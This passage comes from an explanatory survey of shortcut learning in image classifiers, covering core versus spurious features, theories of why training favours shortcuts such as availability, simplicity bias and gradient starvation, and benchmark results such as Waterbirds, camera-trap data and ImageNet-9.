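| 98% | 62.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% |

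Even the lowest score is well above 10%, so the network still used some information from the digits' shapes. Reliance on a shortcut feature is a matter of degree, although the words "aligned" and "conflicting" can make it sound like a choice between two rules.

### The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object but is not part of it.

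To apply this distinction to ImageNet, Singla and Feizi used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the internal units of such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they selected the five units that contributed most to the network's prediction. They showed crowd workers the images that activated each unit most strongly, with the important regions highlighted, and asked whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each case, and Singla and Feizi used the majority answer.

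*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs core and 630 spurious. One feature, which probably corresponds to mountains, was spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for mountain, valley and volcano.

A feature is core or spurious only in relation to a class. An engineer who deleted a classifier's mountain feature to help it recognize ibexes would probably make it worse at recognizing volcanoes. The engineer needs to change the connection between the feature and the label "ibex" instead.

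Singla and Feizi also tested how much a standard ResNet-50 relied on these features by adding mild noise to the regions that contained them. The network correctly labelled 95.4% of test pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. Some regions received more total noise than others, but the researchers found similar trends when they made the amounts similar.

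Some of their other examples are less clearly mistakes. Noise on the neighbouring keys lowered accuracy on "space bar" by 46%. Those keys are not part of the space bar, but without them it looks like a strip of plastic, and a person might not recognise it either.

### Whether reliance on a shortcut feature is an error

Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers to find out why their authors considered a correlation spurious. Only 4% used a causal definition. The most common reason, in 44%, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. In 36% it was irrelevance to the task, in 28% harm, and in 18% the fact that a person would not use the correlation. (Some papers gave several reasons.) One can combine most of these reasons into a single argument:

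1. The designer wants the classifier to label images by certain features, and the cue is not one of them.
2. Changing the cue would not change the true label.
3. The correlation between the cue and the label will be weaker or absent in some of the images that the classifier has to label in use.
4. The mistakes that the cue causes in those images outweigh the help it gives in others.

If all four premises are true, the classifier should not rely on the cue. Each of them has exceptions, though.

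The same feature can be core for one task and a shortcut for another, even when the images are the same. *Navigating* considers a version of the bird task in which the classifier should identify the habitat instead of the bird, which makes the background relevant and the bird's features spurious. An ecologist looking for wetlands might want such a classifier, and a duck in a car park would be a bias-conflicting image for it.

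Bell and Wang give a less contrived case, an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a fish, labeled "tench" after the fish. ImageNet has classes for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person", so the angler is irrelevant only because of the list of labels. Designers also cannot always rely on the features a person would use, because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, they may want a medical classifier to do better than people.

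The premise that changing the cue would not change the true label is easier to accept, because moving a duck into a forest does not make it a landbird. But a cue that has no effect on the label can still be real evidence about it, especially when the core feature is hard to see.

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, that 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, and that, for each kind of bird, the background is unrelated to how the visible parts look. If reeds hide half of a bird and the visible half fits both kinds equally well, seeing water raises the probability that it is a waterbird from 50% to 95%. If the bird is in full view and its features favour "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, water lowers the probability that it is a landbird only to about 98%. A classifier that weighed the evidence this way would use the background without getting clear pictures wrong.

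Singla and colleagues mention a similar case in ImageNet, where the glare of a flame can make a matchstick unrecognisable, but the flame itself is evidence of a matchstick. They therefore designed their training method to discourage the use of other regions only in images known to contain the core features.

*Spawrious* accepts that spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too. The paper calls a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the prediction of a class when no object of that class is present. This criterion is awkward for a classifier whose only labels are "waterbird" and "landbird", because it has to assign one of them even to an empty pond.

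Still, hidden birds are a poor justification for how much the networks that Sagawa and colleagues tested relied on the background. The birds were on top of the scenery, so nothing in the new background could cover them. Yet after short training, the network misclassified most of the images in its worst group. It gave the background far more weight than a clear view of the bird would justify.

A cue may stay correlated with the label wherever the classifier is used, so we can't assume that the correlation will weaken. Bell and Wang give an example from outside image classification. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness is correlated with the tides without affecting them. A model that predicted tides from peak brightness at night might do fairly well, and the correlation will not disappear.

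Chaibub Neto tested what happens when a classifier ignores a cue that stays correlated with the label. He coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained convolutional networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In 98% of the training images, the colour matched the label. He then used linear regression to estimate how much colour contributed to each of the networks' internal features, and subtracted that contribution.

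This adjustment lowered accuracy on test images with the same 98% match, and also at 90%, because the classifier could no longer use the colour. As the match fell to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the unadjusted classifier got steadily worse while the adjusted one remained accurate. The colour was equally irrelevant to the digit's identity in every test, so whether ignoring it improved accuracy depended on the images being classified.

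A cue can also be stable across hospitals and still fail for the patients who matter most. Chest tubes, for example, are missing in people whose collapsed lung is still untreated. "Wherever the model is used" therefore has to cover the kinds of patients as well as the hospitals.

A classifier that uses a shortcut may have higher average accuracy than one that uses only the core feature. For example, suppose a hypothetical classifier uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background. Another also uses the background, and is right on 96% of bias-aligned images and 60% of bias-conflicting ones. The second classifier has higher average accuracy if fewer than one in six images are bias-conflicting. With 5% bias-conflicting images, its average accuracy is 94.2%.

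However, its errors are concentrated in conflicting images, where it is wrong 40% of the time instead of 10%. Bell and Wang discuss CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Models trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well, which would put blond men at a disadvantage. Bell and Wang consider serious harm unlikely here. The same pattern of errors would be much worse in a classifier that missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

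Whether relying on a shortcut feature is an error depends on the task, the range of images the classifier must handle and a judgement about which mistakes matter. Relying on the background is plausibly an error for a bird classifier that is supposed to work on any background. The case for calling it an error is much weaker if the classifier will only ever sort pictures from the source it was trained on.

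### Types of cue

Cues also differ in how strongly they correlate with a class, which affects how researchers can test for them. *Navigating* distinguishes three strengths. A perfect cue appears in every image of one class and in no other class. A semi-perfect cue appears in only one class, but not in all of its images. A soft cue is less regular and can appear in several classes.

Backgrounds, textures and symbols can each have any of these strengths, and each can be world-induced or sampling-induced. They differ more consistently in where they appear in the image and how much of it they cover.

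| Property | Background example | Texture example | Symbol example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: world-induced | Water behind waterbirds | Wrinkled grey skin on elephants | Racing numbers on sports cars (invented) |
| Origin: sampling-induced | A sofa behind cats, because of where owners photograph them | The distortion matched to each class in Corrupted CIFAR-10 | A photographer's signature that happens to be only on waterbird pictures |
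| Place | Around the object: grass around a cow | On the object: elephant skin on the outline of a cat | Beside the object: a metal token next to the lungs |
| Share of the image | Often most of it: a beach behind a distant cow | About as much as the object covers: fur in a close-up of a cat | Usually little: a single coded pixel in a picture of a digit |
| Strength: perfect | Backgrounds that separate healthy from diseased plants in one research dataset | Spots on every mug of one brand and on no other mugs (invented) | Colour patches that identify the class in the ToyColor dataset |
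| Strength: semi-perfect | Snow behind some of the wolves and none of the huskies (invented) | Mud on some of the jeeps and on no other cars (invented) | A museum's stamp on some of the beetle pictures and on no others (invented) |
| Strength: soft | The matching scene behind 95% of the birds in Waterbirds | Rust on most of the vintage cars and a few of the new ones (invented) | The token in the two-hospital example, which appears on scans of both ill and healthy patients |

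## Why training often settles on the shortcut

A network may settle on a shortcut feature even when the core feature predicts the label better, and in several experiments networks relied mostly on the less reliable cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by distinguishing a cue's predictivity from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the image and use it.

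### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set the two properties separately. Every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is therefore a clue to the label, and the predictivity ρ is the probability that this clue is right:

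ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

In the main experiments, the core feature always had a predictivity of 0.90 (μ = 1.282), and the shortcut feature's predictivity was never higher. A μ of 1.036 gives a predictivity of 0.85. Within each class, the two features had a correlation of 0.6.

The researchers turned these two numbers into the network's input, a list of 100 numbers, by multiplying each z by an amplification factor α, spreading it over the list in a random direction and adding the two results. Doubling α_s doubles the shortcut feature's range in the input without making the feature more informative. The researchers could also reduce a feature's availability by nesting, which means first passing it through several random network layers that the classifier then has to undo.

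Because the shortcut feature carries real information, even an ideal classifier would use it to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore presented each trained network with a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They scored its reliance as how closely its answers followed the sign of z_s minus how closely they followed the sign of z_c, and compared this with the statistically optimal classifier:

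shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A bias of zero means the network uses the shortcut feature exactly as much as the evidence justifies. A classifier that uses the background when reeds hide the bird may therefore have a bias of zero.

When the two features were equally predictive, eight-layer networks relied more on the one with more amplification. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut feature even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks than in shallow ones trained on the same data. It was stronger in networks whose hidden units apply a nonlinear function, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), than in networks with purely linear units. Networks also relied more on a lightly nested feature than on a deeply nested one.

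The same thing happened with images. The researchers drew a circle and a square at random places in each picture and used the two hidden numbers to set their colours. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, was biased towards whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, this bias held even if the circle's colour was the less reliable clue.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on natural photographs to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive", and varied how well smiling predicted the label. As smiling became more predictive, accuracy on faces where smiling and the label disagreed fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Backgrounds had a similar effect in the Waterbirds dataset. Hermann and colleagues conclude that smiling must be more available than the core feature. This is a little circular,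 because they infer availability from the networks' reliance on smiling, which availability is supposed to explain.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes that networks first learn the features with the most variance in the raw data. This variance can be measured before training. In a version of Colored MNIST with red and green digits, the paper attributes about 25% of all pixel variance to colour. The proposal also fits the effect of amplification, since multiplying a feature by 4 multiplies its variance by 16.

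### The first step of training

A small calculation shows why amplification matters so much. Logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose it has two inputs, x_s = 4 × z_s and x_c = 1 × z_c, so the amplification ratio is 4. The shortcut feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90. Both weights start at zero.

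If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the cross-entropy loss on one example pushes the weight w_i in the direction y × x_i × (1 − p). At the start, p is 0.5 for every example. With a learning rate η, the first step over the whole dataset therefore changes each weight by

Δw_i = ½ × η × average of (y × x_i) = ½ × η × α_i × μ_i

This is 2.07η for the shortcut feature and 0.64η for the core feature. But the shortcut's input is also four times as large. Its influence on the answer depends on its effective weight, α_i × w_i, which is the number that ends up multiplying z_i:

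Δ(α_i × w_i) = ½ × η × α_i² × μ_i

The effective weights grow by 8.29η and 0.64η, so the shortcut's grows about 13 times faster. Amplification enters the formula squared, and easily outweighs the small difference in predictivity. (Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on squared error instead of cross-entropy, but the ratio after a first step from zero is the same.)

Given the correlation of 0.6, the optimal classifier for these data has effective weights of about 0.84 for the shortcut feature and 2.06 for the core feature. Logistic regression eventually reaches these weights. The shortcut's weight first rises towards 2.07, which would be optimal if the shortcut were the only feature, then falls back to 0.84 as the core feature's weight grows. The loss has a single minimum, and making an input four times larger only makes its optimal weight four times smaller. Amplification therefore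 affects the path of training but not its endpoint, provided that training runs for long enough.

This correction depends on the classes overlapping, so that no rule is perfect. If both features separated the classes without error, larger weights would always lower the loss further, and there would be no best value to return to. Gradient descent then tends towards the boundary with the widest margin (the greatest distance to the nearest examples), and an amplified feature contributes more to that distance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that shortcut features can dominate linear networks too, and can still dominate a network's decisions when the margin is controlled.

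Training is less likely to correct reliance on a shortcut in a nonlinear network than in a linear model. A cue's influence on the output is a product of weights in successive layers, so it grows in proportion to its current size, and a cue learned early can extend its lead over the others. The network can also bend its decision boundary around the examples that the shortcut misclassifies. Once it has fitted those examples individually, they no longer drive it to learn the core feature.

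Hermann and colleagues proved this difference in a limited case: two-layer networks with so many hidden units that training approximates kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. They assumed that each class forms a tight cluster and used a quadratic approximation of the ReLU network's similarity measure. They calculated how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature's amplification.

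A linear network's output is always equally sensitive to both features, but a ReLU network's output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product α × μ. If both features are equally predictive, the feature with the larger product is always the more available one. In the example above, the product is 4.15 for the shortcut feature and 1.28 for the other, so the theorem predicts a bias towards the shortcut.

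The theorem proves the direction of the bias, but not that the bias is large. The two sensitivities are equal for the first eight derivatives and differ only at the ninth. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. That seems too strong for a result about approximated two-layer networks, though their experiments with deeper networks are consistent with the claim.

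### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is that training tends to produce simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have high values and all negative examples have low ones, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the scale.

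Researchers trained networks on data with one simple (single-cut) feature and many complex (five-band) features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others changed neither the networks' performance nor their confidence. The result held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

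Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit above a small photograph. The images in one class show a zero above a car, and those in the other show a one above a truck. Four standard convolutional architectures all reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and replacing the photographs did not change their predictions. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

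Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on one single-cut feature and one three-band feature, relies almost entirely on the single-cut feature, even if that feature has a much smaller gap between the classes. This distinguishes simplicity from amplification, because a feature with a small gap varies less in the input and should be less available as measured by amplification.

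In the most surprising experiment, the simple feature was only 95% predictive, while the complex features, now with seven bands, were still perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. Networks trained without it reached 100%, so there was enough training data to learn the complex features. Accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had evidently fitted most of the examples where the simple feature pointed to the wrong class, but in a way that did not help with new examples.

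Simplicity in these datasets can be measured by counting straight pieces, but there is no obvious way to count the pieces needed to recognise a duck. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses a definition better suited to ordinary pictures, in which a network is simplicity-biased if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space. It finds this bias in networks trained on real photographs. These networks therefore ignore much of the input, although the part they use could still include the core feature.

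### Gradient starvation

The factor (1 − p) in the logistic regression calculation suggests why a network might stop learning after finding one good cue. An image contributes half of the maximum push on the weights at p = 0.5, but only a hundredth at p = 0.99. If the shortcut feature brings every image to 0.99, the push towards any other feature becomes fifty times weaker than at p = 0.5, however useful that feature would be.

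*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated it with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After the researchers moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, different optimisers and the usual ways of preventing overfitting didn't change this.

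Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces a network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two coupled features and two classes, in networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their parameters. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity and availability, so the theory can't be used to determine which of them reduces the response to the weaker feature.

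If overconfidence makes it harder for a network to learn the core feature, limiting confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the predicted probability p away from 1. On CelebA, where the networks had to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

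Another test of the penalty used red and green digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually indicated the wrong label in the test. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. When shown colour without a digit, both the standard and the penalised network still classified by colour. The penalty had left the colour rule in place but allowed the network to learn a second rule based on shape.

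This experiment is weaker evidence about availability than it looks. The researchers randomly changed a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict only 75% of them, while colour matched 80% or 90%, depending on the part of the training set. Even the best possible classifier for the training images would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed, and would have failed the test. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the penalty's settings using the test conditions, and say the results should be read only as a probe of what the method can do.

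### Early learning and memorised exceptions

When a shortcut feature is easy to learn, its effect is visible early in training. Nam and colleagues tracked the loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. With digits as the target and colour as the shortcut feature, the loss on aligned images quickly dropped to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose before it began to fall. When they made colour the target instead, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

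Nam and colleagues used the network's early preference for the shortcut to build a training method. One network learns with a loss that exaggerates its early preferences, and a second network gives more weight to the images that the first has difficulty classifying. When colour was aligned with class in 99.5% of the training images, the method raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. The method never receives colour labels, so its success suggests that early mistakes identified many of the images in which colour and class conflict. Their work describes when a network learns the shortcut more than why one attribute is easier to learn than another.

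Later in training, the network still has to fit the images that the shortcut gets wrong. It can learn the core feature, or it can keep the shortcut and memorise those images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a network much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data can increase errors on minority groups, even as average accuracy improves. They attribute this to a tendency of training to reach solutions that memorise fewer examples.

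For example, suppose that 950 of 1,000 training images are aligned and 50 are conflicting, and that the core feature is hard to read in 10% of the images. A network that uses the shortcut has to memorise 50 images, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise 100. If we keep only 50 of the aligned images, the network that uses the shortcut still has to memorise 50, but the one that uses the core feature has to memorise only about 10.

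Giving the conflicting images more weight in the loss doesn't change these counts. Consistent with this, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that in large networks, discarding majority images lowered the error on the minority, but giving the minority more weight did not. In their simulations and experiments, the two properties of the data that mattered most were the proportions of the groups and how noisy the spurious feature was compared with the core feature. The argument applies only to networks large enough to memorise the training images, so it can't explain why a small network would prefer a shortcut.

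### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations overlap, and more than one could be true of the same network. They do suggest different ways of reducing reliance on the shortcut:

| Explanation | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Availability | Make the shortcut feature smaller or fainter without making it less predictive |
| Simplicity bias | Make the shortcut feature require a more complicated boundary |
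| Gradient starvation | Prevent the network from becoming very confident |
| Memorised exceptions | Use a smaller network, or discard aligned images |

They also differ on what happens as training continues. With the same 950 aligned and 50 conflicting images, p starts at 0.5 everywhere, so the aligned images contribute 475 units to the gradient and the conflicting ones 25. Once the network follows the shortcut with 99% confidence, the aligned images contribute 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 units and the conflicting ones 50 × 0.99 = 49.5, about five times as much.

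*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that capable networks can overcome simplicity bias because minority examples drive further learning once the shortcut feature can no longer reduce the loss. In gradient starvation, aligned images also stop providing a training signal, but if there are no minority examples, nothing remains to push the network towards the core feature. If there are minority examples, the network may either learn the core feature or memorise them.

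LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) worked out part of the answer mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number on its own predicts the label. The third number is the shortcut feature, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. They trained a two-layer ReLU network in small steps, with fresh examples at each step.

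The shortcut feature grows exponentially in the first phase of training. The core feature does too, but from a much smaller start. The network soon classifies the aligned examples confidently, and its growing reliance on the shortcut suppresses the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ shrinks fast enough as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and to 0% on conflicting ones. This holds even with about as much training data as the network would need to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut.

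When λ stays constant, the shortcut feature stops growing once the network's confidence in it reaches about 1 − λ, for example 90% if one example in ten is an exception. The core feature may then catch up. In a simplified model with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that it grows exponentially at the rate

R(λ) = 2 × λ × (1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 for 10% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. By this formula, the core feature grows almost thirty times more slowly with 0.1% exceptions than with 10%, so whether it emerges could depend on how long training lasts. In simulations of the full network with d = 100, the core feature emerged when λ was large enough, although the shortcut feature remained. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not yet proved this for networks with many hidden units. A rule about two binary numbers is also far simpler than a rule for recognising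 birds.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make a related prediction about how the amount of training data affects which rule a model learns. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of the rule plus whatever the rule leaves unexplained. For example, a shortcut feature with 5% exceptions leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per image. If a perfect core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter total description after about 35,000 images.

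Networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark learned simple features before complex ones, as the theory predicted. According to the theory, collecting more images should eventually help if the same proportion of them are exceptions to the shortcut, but it won't help if there are no exceptions.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) discusses evidence that training methods that don't use gradients also favour simple solutions, so gradient descent may not be the reason training settles on shortcuts. One explanation is the volume hypothesis, which holds that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complex ones, so even a random search would usually find a simple rule. If this is right, gradient starvation could strengthen the preference for simple rules, but it wouldn't be the original cause.

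A good i.i.d. score may also require some reliance on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, a trade-off between avoiding these features and scoring well on i.i.d. data. A developer who chooses among networks by i.i.d. test score may therefore select the ones that use the shortcut more.

### Encoding a feature and using it

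A network that ignores the core feature may not have learned it, or may have learned it but given it little weight. A network encodes a feature if the feature can be recovered from its activations, and uses the feature if changing it changes the answer. Swap tests and shuffling measure use, so they can't show whether a network encodes a feature it ignores.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by dividing a network into two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers (2,048 in a ResNet-50), and the last layer combines those numbers into a score for each label. The researchers trained a network normally, froze all the earlier layers, and trained a new last layer on a small dataset with the same number of images in each group.

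On CelebA, replacing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The researchers then removed all the blond men, the rarest group, from the data used to train the earlier layers. Worst-group accuracy was 21.7% before they replaced the last layer and 89.0% afterwards. The earlier layers had encoded hair colour well enough to classify blond men, even though their training data contained none.

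They found a similar gap with Waterbirds, where a network trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on complete pictures but 94.6% when the birds were on plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but it often classified complete pictures by their backgrounds instead.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used the images made by Shah and colleagues, and built variants that replaced the photograph of a car or truck with a second digit or an item of clothing. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the core feature with high accuracy if it was a digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck. When the researchers reduced the correlation to 99%, a new last layer could recover the cars and trucks too, almost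 as accurately as a network trained on the photographs alone.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task with cars and trucks and argues that the networks that failed on it had still learned something about the photographs. When the analysis keeps only the top-ranked components of the trained networks, which the paper treats as their most important features, the networks do respond to the photographs. If that is right, the experiments by Shah and colleagues show that the networks didn't use the photographs, but leave open how much information about them the networks encoded.

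Last-layer retraining needs images from every group, including the rare ones, and someone has to know which cue defines the groups. Most of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them many core features before they saw the shortcut. Without this pretraining, the method worked much worse on the small Waterbirds dataset but still worked on CelebA.

Retraining only the last layer also doesn't undo every preference. Kirichenko and colleagues did this to an ImageNet network using pictures with altered textures, then tested it on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. The share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on the altered pictures reached 81.4%, so the earlier layers evidently matter too.

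Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how core and spurious features develop inside a network. They mostly used artificial inputs in which one set of +1s and −1s determined the core feature and another set determined the spurious one. In one version, each feature was the product of the numbers in its set. A product of ten numbers is much harder for a network to learn than a product of four, so the researchers could control each feature's complexity by changing the size of its set.

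The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious correlation was stronger or the spurious feature was simpler. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the correlation was 99%. When data were limited, the delay led to worse results on balanced tests. A network that still relies on a shortcut at the end of training may therefore have still been learning the core feature when training stopped.

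The hidden units divided into two groups, one responding mainly to the spurious feature and the other to the core feature. The first group kept responding to the spurious feature after the network had learned the core one. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helps mainly by reducing the weights on that group's outputs, which explains how changing only one layer can have a large effect.

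Their results also show that networks do not always learn the shortcut first, although the pattern Nam and colleagues observed is common. For some artificial features that build up in stages, like many features of real images, the network learned the core and spurious features at the same time. Methods like that of Nam and colleagues, which treat early mistakes as a sign of conflicting images, can fail completely in such cases.

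If different units handle different features, removing the right units should reduce reliance on the shortcut without retraining. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, tested this by keeping a trained network's weights fixed and learning only which units or filters to switch off. One of their tests used digits on coloured backgrounds, with the colour matching the digit in 99.7% of the training images. On a test set without this correlation, the original network scored 66.1%, and it scored 90.8% after they removed about 35% of its parameters.

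Removing units at random made the network worse, and removing those with the smallest weights never improved it. The remaining parts must therefore have contained a fairly good rule for recognising digits, which the other parts had been overriding. In one respect this is stronger evidence than last-layer retraining provides, because the smaller network uses only weights from the original training.

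However, the search for units to remove is itself a form of training. It gives extra weight to conflicting images and uses labels for the shortcut feature, or estimates of them based on the mistakes of a second, briefly trained network. The 90.8% score also depends on using a validation set without the correlation to choose the best version. Without that choice, the score was 88.3%.

The method did not always find a better network. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4% when 95% of the training images were aligned, but lowered it from 26.9% to 23.1% when 99% were. Training the reduced network further, with more weight on the conflicting images, raised accuracy in the 99% case to 42.4%. De Moura Matos and colleagues note that pruning can work only if the original network already contains a part that doesn't depend on the shortcut. In the 99% case, either the network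 contained no such part or their search failed to find it.

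## Background cues: recognising the scene instead of the object

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. The third, also taken by the sea, was labelled "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures can't show why the service failed, since the cows may also have been smaller or at an unusual angle.

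### Camera traps at familiar and new locations

The main experiment by Beery and colleagues used camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or motion. The background at each location hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Location is a confounder because it determines both the background and which species are likely to appear.

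The researchers took Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on pictures from ten of the locations. They tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations.

| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Pictures cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

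Cropping the images to the animals nearly halved the gap in error between new and familiar locations, from 22.0 to 11.4 points. The error at new locations was still more than twice the error at familiar ones, which suggests that scenery did not cause the whole gap. A rectangle around an animal still contains some scenery, so the background may explain part of the remaining gap, but the cameras also differed in type, lighting and angle. Beery and colleagues think the mix of species is a less likely explanation, because it was similar overall in the two sets of locations.

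Newer models have the same difficulty when tested farther from where their training images were taken. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report in *WildIng* that a model trained on African camera-trap images was 84.77% accurate on African images but only 16.17% accurate on the American images. The model was CLIP, trained on captioned pictures from the web, with a small trainable adapter added. Africa and America have different animals as well as different landscapes, so this drop is even weaker evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

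### Waterbirds

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the background by pasting the same kinds of animal onto different scenes. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset this way, using photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The background matched the bird's label in 95% of the 4,795 training images.

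The table extends the earlier results with worst-group accuracy on the training images and a third training setting. Each model is a ResNet-50 trained to minimise the average loss.

| Training | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
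| 300 passes | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |

After 300 passes through the training data, the network classified every training image correctly, including all the birds on mismatched scenes. It still misclassified 40% of new images in its worst group, so it had probably memorised many of the mismatched images.

Waterbirds has only two labels, and the experimenters chose how strongly the background correlates with the label. Its results show that a network can rely heavily on the background when it predicts the label in the training data, but they do not measure how much networks trained on ordinary photographs do so.

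### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues studied ordinary photographs. Their nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) had 5,045 training and 450 test images each. They made seven altered versions of this dataset, which they call ImageNet-9:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | covered by a black rectangle | unchanged |
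| Only-BG-T | covered by tiles copied from the background | unchanged |
| No-FG | replaced by a black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in a fixed order |

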